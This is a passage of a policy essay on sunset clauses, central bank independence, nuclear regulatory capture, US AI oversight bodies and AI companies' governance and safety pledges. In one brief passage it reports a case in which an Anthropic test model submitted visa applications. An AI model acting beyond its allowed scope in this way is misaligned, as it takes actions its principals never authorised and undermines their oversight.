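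They had expected emergency powers to save lives, and they think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. The data can't establish this, because countries with powerful executives may also have worse hospitals or more corrupt building inspectors, and statistical controls can miss such differences. The findings also concern the size of a power and how easily a government can get it, so they provide little evidence on whether an end date helps.

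### Making renewal harder

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that each renewal of emergency powers should need a larger majority. A simple majority could approve an emergency for about two months. The next two months would need 60 percent, the following two 70 percent, and anything longer 80 percent. A governing party could then start an emergency alone but would need its opponents' votes to continue it for long.

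None of the House votes on Section 702 in 2026 would have met this standard. The three-year renewal got 55 percent, the 45-day extension 70 percent and the June extension 48 percent. But most critics of Section 702 accept the surveillance of foreigners and object only to the searches for Americans. A fifth of the House could have ended both the surveillance and the searches, or demanded something unrelated, such as the ban on a digital currency. Rising majorities are therefore a poor fit for a power that a country may need indefinitely, though they suit a crisis that should pass.

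South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, in which parliament can extend a state of emergency once by a simple majority but needs 60 percent after that. When COVID-19 arrived, the government instead used an ordinary disaster law that let a minister extend the measures month by month, and they lasted two years. A strict limit on one power is of little use if a looser law allows nearly the same thing. Trump similarly used another law to replace his emergency tariffs.

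Compulsory review works best if the power ends when nobody carries out the review. Most Texas state agencies come up for abolition periodically, typically every 12 years. A commission studies each agency beforehand and recommends changes, and the agency closes unless the legislature votes to continue it. Congress could skip its six-monthly reviews of emergencies because skipping them had no consequences. Senator Mike Lee has proposed ending every new emergency after 30 days unless Congress approves it, which would restore much of the control Congress lost after *Chadha*.

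### End dates for powers over AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of "at least 6 months" in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and governments were to impose a moratorium if companies didn't agree to pause quickly. Unlike the Roman dictator's six-month limit, this was a minimum, and the letter set no date by which governments would have to give up the power. Requiring a larger majority for each renewal would suit a moratorium like this, because writing the safety rules is a task that could be finished.

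The EU's AI Act already sets a time limit on one power. For five years from August 2024, the European Commission may amend some parts of the law, including the amount of computing power above which the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object in time, which leaves the burden on those who want to end it.

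The Export Administration Act, which authorized American export controls, expired in August 2001. President Bush declared an emergency and kept the controls in force under the emergency powers law, and presidents renewed that emergency every year until Congress passed a new export law in 2018. The government now uses export controls to restrict sales of AI chips.

An end date can also stop oversight that has broad support. After 2007 the US government inspected chemical plants for weaknesses that terrorists could exploit. In July 2023, days before the programme was due to expire, the House voted by 409 to 1 to extend it. Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the inspectors lost their authority. Two years later Congress still hadn't restored it.

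AI companies that disliked safety inspections could try the same tactic, and they would need to persuade only one chamber, or perhaps one senator. A legislature could reduce this risk by setting different terms for different powers, such as making the power to inspect models permanent but having the power to halt training expire after a few months. If an inspection power had an end date, a grace period like the one in Section 702 would let inspectors finish their work while legislators debated the next law.

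## Independent agencies and the separation of duties

Until a power expires, a lot depends on who holds it. Under the delegation model, a legislature should choose someone whose aims are close to its own. Yet many governments let a central bank set interest rates, appoint bankers who worry more about inflation than ministers do, and make them hard to dismiss.

### Why a government might choose a banker who disagrees with it

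Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) describes a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it says it won't build dams to protect them. But once enough people live there, building dams will be its best policy. People expect this, so they build the houses. Kydland and Prescott thought promises about inflation fail for the same reason. Robert Barro and David Gordon's *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (1983) analyses that case.

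A simple version shows the problem. Workers and companies agree on wages for the coming year, expecting inflation of e percent. The government then chooses the actual rate, p. If p turns out higher than e, prices rise faster than wages and companies hire more people. The government dislikes inflation, but it also wants more employment than the economy normally provides, and getting it would take two points of unexpected inflation. Its loss is

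p² + 0.5(p − e − 2)²

where 0.5 is the weight it gives to employment compared with stable prices.

If people believe the government's promise of zero inflation and the government keeps it, the loss is 2. But after people have agreed on their wages, the government can reduce its loss to 1.33 by setting inflation at 0.67. If people expect inflation of e, the government's best choice is (e + 2)/3, which equals e only when e is 1. People therefore expect 1, the government chooses 1, and the loss is 3. Employment is no higher than it would have been with zero inflation.

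In a second paper that year, Barro and Gordon asked whether concern for its reputation would lead a government to keep its promise. In this example, breaking the promise gains the government 0.67 now. If people then expect inflation of 1 for the next year before they trust it again, that year's loss is higher by 1. The government is better off keeping its promise if its discount factor is at least 0.67. A government that is confident of staying in office would easily meet this condition, but one that expects to lose an election soon might not.

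In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed another solution, giving the decision to a banker who cares less about employment than the government does. If the banker's weight on employment is 0.1, people will expect inflation of 0.2, and the banker will choose that rate. By the government's measure, the loss is 2.04, almost as low as if the government had kept its promise.

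A banker who ignored employment altogether would do slightly better, with a loss of exactly 2, but only if nothing unexpected happened. Suppose that after people agree on wages, a shock such as a jump in oil prices changes the employment gap of 2 by a random amount. A little extra inflation would then reduce the shock's effect on employment. The table shows the government's average loss.

| Who sets inflation | No shocks | Typical shock of 1 point | Typical shock of 4 points |
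|---|---|---|---|
| The government | 3.00 | 3.33 | 8.33 |
| A banker with a weight of 0.1 | 2.04 | 2.46 | 8.78 |
| A banker who ignores employment | 2.00 | 2.50 | 10.00 |

When shocks are modest, the best banker dislikes inflation more than the government does but still cares somewhat about jobs. Once a typical shock exceeds about 3.3 points, the government does better than this banker.

Bennett McCallum objected to this kind of solution in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995). He was mainly criticising Carl Walsh's plan to give central bankers contracts that penalise them for inflation. McCallum argued that the plan only relocates the problem, because a government tempted to create inflation will be just as tempted not to enforce the contract. Rogoff's banker has the same weakness. Once people expect inflation of 0.2, the government could overrule the banker, set inflation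 at 0.73 and reduce its loss from 2.04 to 1.61. If people expect it to do this, they will go back to expecting inflation of 1.

The banker therefore helps only if the government would lose more by overruling him than the 0.43 it would gain. A statute can create such a loss because repealing it takes months of public debate. By the time the new law passes, people have adjusted their wages and the government can no longer surprise them. Pressing the banker in private is faster and harder to see, so a long fixed term matters as much as the formal power to set rates.

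### Evidence from central banks

In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged about 3 percent inflation a year. Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent, averaged about 8 percent. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment, so countries seemed to get low inflation without losing output or jobs.

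Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) studied up to 72 countries and found that legal independence of the central bank was associated with lower inflation only in the rich ones. In developing countries, how often the head of the central bank changed was a better predictor of inflation. This fits Madison's complaint about parchment barriers, though high inflation can also be a reason to dismiss a central banker.

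Adam Posen disputed the causal claim in the 1990s. He argued that banks and other financial companies oppose inflation, and that where they are politically strong, they get both low inflation and a law protecting the central bank. Germans also remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and might have voted out a government that allowed much inflation, regardless of the Bundesbank's legal status.

Britain provides a better test because its government's announcement surprised almost everyone. In May 1997, days after winning an election, the government announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. Over the following weeks, the inflation rate implied by government bond prices fell by roughly half a percentage point. The country's bankers and its memories of inflation could not have changed so quickly, so investors must have thought the announcement itself made low inflation more likely.

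The 1998 law that followed lets the Treasury take back control of interest rates from the bank in extreme economic circumstances, but the order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. This is a good answer to McCallum, because the government can act in a real emergency but can't do it quietly.

Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, had an easier way to overrule his central bank, which was to dismiss its governor. He wanted lower interest rates, and he dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021. Official inflation rose from about 16 percent at the time of the third dismissal to more than 85 percent in October 2022. The war in Ukraine raised prices around the world that year, but inflation was far lower in most countries.

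Independent central bankers can also be wrong. In 2021 the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank, both independent, judged that the rise in prices would soon pass. In 2022 inflation exceeded 9 percent in the United States and 10 percent in the euro area. People who lost their savings or jobs as a result couldn't vote against the officials who made the mistake.

### When delegation to unelected officials is legitimate

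Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy can properly hand decisions to people it can't easily remove. He calls bodies that really are independent trustees, and distinguishes them from agencies that ministers direct from day to day. His main conditions for creating a trustee are roughly these:

- Legislators can state the goal clearly enough for the public to check whether the agency is meeting it.
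- Society's preferences about the goal are fairly settled.
- An elected government would be tempted to break its own promise to pursue the goal.
- The agency has tools that experts outside it expect to work.
- The agency won't have to make big choices about values, or about who gains and who loses.

Price stability meets these conditions fairly well. Anyone can compare inflation with a target of 2 percent, and few voters want prices to rise by 10 percent a year. The last condition is harder to meet, because central banks' huge bond purchases after 2008 raised the value of assets that mostly belong to richer people. Tucker worries that central banks took on too much. He thinks a trustee should have several missions only if they are closely connected and combining them clearly improves the results, and that each mission should then have its own decision-making committee.

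A frontier AI regulator with wide powers would fail several of these tests. No figure measures safety as well as the inflation rate measures price stability, people disagree deeply about how much risk is acceptable, and a decision to halt a model could shift billions of dollars between companies.

But governments do have a commitment problem with AI. If a government promises to block any model that fails a safety test, it will be tempted to approve a failing model anyway once a company has spent billions of dollars training it and a foreign rival is close behind. Companies that expect this will spend less on passing the test. Tucker's conditions therefore support giving a trustee a narrower job, such as deciding whether a model exceeds a limit on help with biological weapons, while legislators set the limit and decide what happens to models that exceed it.

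### The agency that promoted and regulated nuclear power

In 1954 Congress told the US Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage a private nuclear power industry and to protect the public from the industry's hazards. The commission also made the country's nuclear weapons.

Its two duties soon came into conflict. In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build an experimental reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. The commission's own safety advisers warned that nobody yet knew enough to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. The commission approved construction anyway and refused to publish the warning. Unions sued, but in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit. In 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

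In 1957 the commission published an estimate that a very bad reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. It began an update in 1964, when companies were planning much larger reactors. The new results were worse, and the commission kept them from the public until 1973. In small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, emergency cooling water failed to reach the heated core of a model reactor. At the commission's 1972 hearings on its cooling rules, some engineers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the rules were safe enough.

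Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom later gave a general explanation for this kind of failure in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). If someone has two tasks and only one has results that are easy to see, rewarding those results will draw effort away from the other task. Congress could see how many reactors were built, but nobody could count the accidents that careful regulation had prevented.

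The Atomic Energy Commission is a common example of capture, but the label fits loosely. The commission was legally required to help the industry from the start, so it was never a neutral regulator that companies had to win over. The congressional committee that supervised it also wanted more reactors. In the delegation model's terms, the principal and the agent shared a bias, so inspection by that committee was unlikely to help much. Outsiders did more to expose the problem, including the judges who found in 1971 that the commission had made a mockery of an environmental law and the scientists who cross-examined its experts in 1972.

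In 1957, long before the commission's end, Congress gave the safety advisers a permanent place in law and required the commission to publish their reports on reactors. This stopped the commission from hiding their warnings, though the advisers still couldn't block a reactor.

In 1974 Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety in January 1975, and another agency took over research and weapons. The regulators mostly kept the same staff and habits. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found signs that the new regulator still sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

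Critics later made the opposite complaint, that a regulator responsible only for safety had become too cautious, like the inspectors in the delegation model. The commission approved no construction of new power reactors from 1978 until 2012. Rising costs and weak demand explain much of the gap, but in 2024 Congress told the commission to rewrite its mission so that regulation wouldn't unnecessarily limit nuclear power. Dividing the duties removed one bias and may have created another, so somebody above the regulator still has to weigh safety against other goals.

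Combining promotion and regulation in one body can be much worse than separating them. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the industry had captured its regulators, and Japan created a separate regulator.

### Public overseers of AI

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers over frontier AI, and it both regulates and promotes the technology, as the old Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power. Its AI Office has been able to demand changes to models since August 2026, but it also coordinates AI policy and helps European companies adopt and develop AI. The AI Act requires the national authorities that enforce other parts of the law to act independently and without bias, but it does not separate enforcement from the Commission's other work of proposing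 EU laws and promoting EU industry. The title of a 2025 German draft law to apply the act refers to both supervising the market and promoting innovation.

Creating a separate EU agency would be difficult because, under case law that began with *Meroni* in 1958, EU institutions can delegate only limited discretion to other bodies. But the Commission could at least put the staff who investigate models under different managers from the staff who help European companies, and publish the investigators' findings. The EU's courts can also review the Commission's fines, so a company has a remedy if it can show what went wrong.

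Britain and the United States created AI safety institutes in November 2023 without passing laws to set their purposes. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued its work on dangerous capabilities and gained a new team to study criminal misuse.

The United States went further in June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center still tests American models for national security risks, but the department also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. This made the center partly an advocate for the companies whose models it tests.

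Neither change needed a vote in the legislature. Elected governments made both, and in Tucker's view a body without a settled goal should stay under political control. But a company or citizen who relied on the old purpose had no legal claim, and a later government could redirect either body just as easily.

In June 2026, Trump signed an order that moved American policy closer to the intelligence agencies. Its aims included strengthening cybersecurity and keeping America's lead in AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* (2026), the order asks companies to let the government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency runs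 the secret tests that help decide which models are covered. It has the expertise to judge whether a model can break into computers, but it also does this kind of hacking, so function creep would be easy.

### The president's power to dismiss agency heads

For most of the past century, Congress could try to protect an agency's purpose by limiting the president's power to fire its leaders. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer protection laws. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and by law the president could remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025, President Trump fired its two Democratic members without alleging any of these. He told them that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

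In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on 29 June, the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the limit on dismissal was unconstitutional. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, that officials who use part of it act on his behalf, and that he can't be responsible for them unless he can dismiss them. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection for the same agency.

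Roberts's argument about accountability has some force. Voters can't remove an FTC commissioner, so they need to be able to hold the president responsible for what the commission does. Roberts also doubted that independent agencies are as independent as they seem, since officials who don't fear the president may end up serving members of Congress.

But the president must also obey the laws Congress passes, and an official who could be fired for enforcing a law against his wishes might not enforce it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority had turned the president's duty to carry out the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws", as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports.

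The decision covers only FTC commissioners, but dozens of other commissions have similar protections. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss the members of any such commission at will if it issues binding rules, judges cases or sues on the government's behalf. A new AI commission with powers like those would almost certainly be in the same position.

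The Federal Reserve is the exception. Trump tried to fire one of its governors, Lisa Cook, in August 2025, after a housing official accused her of mortgage fraud. On the same day as the FTC ruling, the Supreme Court voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) to let her stay while her case continues. It held that before dismissing a governor, the president must tell her what evidence he has and let her answer it. He also needs a serious reason, the Court held, since otherwise he could use any alleged misstep as an excuse to install someone who agreed with him, and governors would vote with that in mind.

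Roberts explained the difference with a historical example of commitment. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that it became almost worthless, and had to "tie its own hands" by creating a bank that it didn't control. The first two national banks were also free from presidential control, and he held that the Federal Reserve continues their tradition. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* points out that the Court didn't fully define what counts as a good reason for a firing, so Trump could try again.

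The dissenters in the FTC case asked why only monetary policy should get this protection. Kydland and Prescott's theory can't explain that limit, because it applies equally to building on flood plains and to inflation. Roberts's exception depends on history, and an AI regulator has no eighteenth-century predecessor.

Congress can still restrict what an agency does, even if it can't protect the people who run it from being fired. The Congressional Research Service mentions procedural rules, a minimum number of members for decisions, and a requirement for more than a simple majority. If an AI commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needed four votes to act against a company, at least one member of the other party would have to agree. But the president could fire both of those members, as Trump did at the FTC, leaving too few to act against any company.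 The four-vote rule would therefore protect companies from a president who wanted to misuse the commission, but it would also let a president who wanted no regulation stop enforcement by firing members.

Separating testing from enforcement might be more promising. Officials whom the president could dismiss would enforce the rules, while a separate body would test models with their developers' consent and publish the results. The Court left open whether Congress can protect officials from dismissal if they exercise no executive power. The testers might qualify, although no court has decided this. The nuclear safety advisers had a similar role after 1957. They couldn't stop a president from ignoring a warning, but the public would know that he had received it.

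Congress could also take back powers that it granted only because it expected the agencies to be independent. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in a concurring opinion that a president would probably veto such a law, so Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto.

### What the Super Intelligence Force has done

Trump gave the Super Intelligence Force no independence. According to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*, it reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It also combines duties, as the Atomic Energy Commission did, because it has to both keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests.

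Its leaders have other jobs that affect how they might use it. Clayton, the chair, oversees intelligence agencies that want to use advanced AI. Emil Michael is the defence official who negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memo calling it a security risk. Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC, and since the June ruling the president can dismiss him at will. The fourth leader, Scott Kupor, runs the government's personnel office and was previously a managing partner at the large venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*.

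The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It commissioned the president's science advisers to write a report on AI risks, covering cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and control of the models. The force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. The charter gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the force's own report should cover opportunities as well as risks.

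The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week, its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate slow incident reporting or inadequate fixes. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems.

The threat was firm, but the force has no published power to punish anyone. Its members have such powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's agency can sue a company, and Michael's department can stop buying from it or try to designate it a supply chain risk again. A company that receives a request from the force therefore has reason to comply even if no law requires it to. Republican political theorists would call this domination, because the company can't tell which power it might face or challenge its use in advance. The warnings may still be useful, since the government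 could learn about a dangerous failure within days instead of from the newspapers.

On 5 November the Justice Department created a task force of its own. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will work with Clayton to stop foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters from compromising American AI. The task force could protect the public, but its stated targets are people who might attack or abuse the technology. It doesn't directly address a company that builds an unsafe model with good intentions.

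The force met six companies on 3 December to discuss the voluntary accord they had signed with Trump in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent committee of each board to review compliance by then. They also agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. These are the most concrete results of the force's first two months, and all depend on the companies keeping their word.

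## Promises by AI companies and who checks them

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also justify their power by a stated purpose. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* says the company's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people) benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The public never voted to give either company this job. Both have tried to earn trust by limiting themselves through rules about who controls the company, published safety policies and outside checks.

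### OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it set up a business under the nonprofit's control to raise money. The nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive and had no duty to make money for investors. In November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

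OpenAI's directors had acted within their powers when they dismissed the company's leader, but if they had refused to take him back, they might have had no company left to control. In Myerson's theory, a leader's captains can bring him down if he cheats them. OpenAI's employees used the same kind of power to get their leader reinstated. Many of them also stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale, which his dismissal put at risk.

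In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. But attorneys general can go to court to protect a charity's assets, so OpenAI needed to satisfy Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where it has its headquarters. According to Delaware News (2025), OpenAI changed the plan after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. In a May 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) told Bonta that the nonprofit would stay in control.

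OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of it and Microsoft owns 27 percent, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*. The Foundation controls the corporation through a separate right to appoint and remove its directors.

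Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* explains that Jennings wanted to keep the profit motive from diluting the safety mission, keep the nonprofit in control and make sure the nonprofit was treated fairly. Under the terms she obtained, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. A Foundation committee can halt a model's release, and OpenAI must notify Jennings before making significant changes to its governance.

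Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The nonprofit's board did assert itself in November 2023, but it lost, which does little to support OpenAI's case. Overlapping membership also weakens the oversight. When the restructuring closed, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the corporation, so the Foundation's directors were mostly overseeing themselves. Jennings's terms gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two Foundation directors had no seat on the corporation's board.

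OpenAI has an outside check, since Jennings can take the company to court if it breaks its terms. Her successors will have the same power but may care less about using it.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it had sold shares to the public by 20 November 2026 (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Its main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of the directors, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic says the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined.

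The table shows who chooses whom at the two companies.

| Position | Who appoints and removes the holder |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation director | The Foundation's own board |
| Director of OpenAI's business | The Foundation |
| Anthropic trustee | The trustees |
| Anthropic director, majority of seats | The Trust |
| Anthropic director, other seats | Shareholders, with the founders casting 50.1 percent of the votes |
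| Chief executive of either business | That business's board |

The Trust can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to elect directors willing to do so. In October 2026 it also lacked a working majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that one of the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant and that the chief executive broke ties. Amodei and the two other directors whom the Trust hadn't chosen could therefore win a vote that all the Trust's directors opposed. The Trust could have gained a majority by filling the seat.

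Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's seven founders control the 50.1 percent through a single share, and that each founder has one vote on how to use it. The company justified this by describing them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The arrangement protects the company from investors who want it to care only about profit, but protection against the founders changing their minds is left to the Trust.

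It is less clear who can change the Trust itself. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* collected early statements that a large enough majority of shareholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. The Trust's founding agreement isn't public, so outsiders couldn't work out exactly how. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares, gave more detail. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust.

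If he is right, the lesson of November 2023 is worrying. A founder and the employees of OpenAI defeated its board by threatening to wreck the company, and the same coalition at Anthropic could win by an ordinary vote. Employees might well side with the Trust against a reckless founder, but a safety decision that cost the company a great deal would probably cost them a great deal too.

The founders' special share disappears once most of them have left. The board will then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have run large organisations, but neither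 made his career in AI safety.

People whom Anthropic's models might hurt have no role in checking whether the company keeps its promises. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue the directors of such a company for neglecting its public purpose. Because Anthropic was never a charity, no attorney general oversees it the way Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, oversees OpenAI.

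### The pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) published a Responsible Scaling Policy that sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous their abilities were, and listed safeguards for each level. The company would test a model during training each time the effective computing power used to train it had quadrupled. If the model was close to a level whose safeguards weren't ready, the company would stop training. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

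Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, described this commitment as perhaps the policy's most notable feature. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced the pledge in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call this version the policy's most significant update yet.

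| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must hold back | It lacks the safeguards that a model's level requires | It has a clear lead, or all its close rivals have strong safeguards and it doesn't |
| Whether rivals' conduct matters | Only in an extreme emergency | In both cases |
| Who decides whether a model is safe enough | The policy's tests and listed safeguards | Usually the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy |
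| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting the Trust | The board, after consulting the Trust |

The promised delays in Version 3.0 cover only models that could speed up AI research enough to make two years' progress in one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until it matches them.

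In both situations, the company gives up relatively little by holding back, because nobody is close behind or because everyone else is being careful too. Version 3.0 doesn't promise a delay when several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) added in July that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but nobody could prove that it hadn't done so.

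When Anthropic announced the change, one reason it gave was that its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer trial that it supported in a real laboratory also gave unclear results. Anthropic also said that the federal government had become more interested in competitiveness than safety, and that some safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. A report by the research organisation RAND found that security against hackers working for the most capable states was "currently not possible".

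The most important reason was competition. The new policy says that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

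This argument is weakest in the situation that the 2023 pledge covered, when Anthropic lacked safeguards that its own model needed. Suppose three careless developers each add one percentage point a year to the chance of a catastrophe, and a careful one adds a quarter of a point. If the careful developer stops, the total falls from 3.25 points to 3. But if its customers and researchers move to the others and raise their risk by just a twelfth, the total returns to 3.25. A developer without the safeguards its model needs might be as dangerous as the others and add a full point. The others' risk would then have to rise by a third to cancel the benefit of its stopping.

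In a footnote to the first version in 2023, Anthropic also wrote that other companies' dangerous models wouldn't make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, because reasoning that way could start a "race to the bottom". It made one exception, for an emergency such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and said it would consult governments before using that exception. In February 2026, Anthropic said the competitive situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

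Supporters of the first version had compared it to the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post about the change, accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did exactly that. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some no longer see any value in such promises from AI companies.

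The pledge was never a strong commitment device, because the policy always let the board amend its terms, a procedure that Anthropic disclosed from the start and later used. The pledge worked while it was fairly easy to keep. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons, which it had in place by May 2025, and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies. The company removed the pledge when it expected the next safeguards to be much harder. Time inconsistency predicts this, even if everyone at Anthropic was sincere in 2023.

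The company promised to keep a pause affordable, but its other commitments now make that harder. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion on hand. A supplier can enforce a contract in court, but nobody could enforce the promise about a pause.

The policy also changes often. Anthropic lists four versions from September 2023 to May 2025, and it issued five more between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes made the policy stricter. Version 3.4 requires the Trust to approve outside reviewers and lets the Trust request a review at any time. But Version 3.0 gave the full risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, whereas Version 3.4 promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly edited copy.

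In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a military drone project, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed both pledges from its AI principles in February 2025. Two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to support national security.

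### Scoring the White House promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, for example, to test models before release and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) broke the commitments into specific actions and checked whether each company had publicly shown that it was taking them.

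OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was just over 50 percent. Eleven companies, including Meta, Nvidia and IBM, scored zero on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues blame much of the uncertainty on the design of the commitments, which were often vague and gave nobody the job of monitoring the companies or telling the public what they had done.

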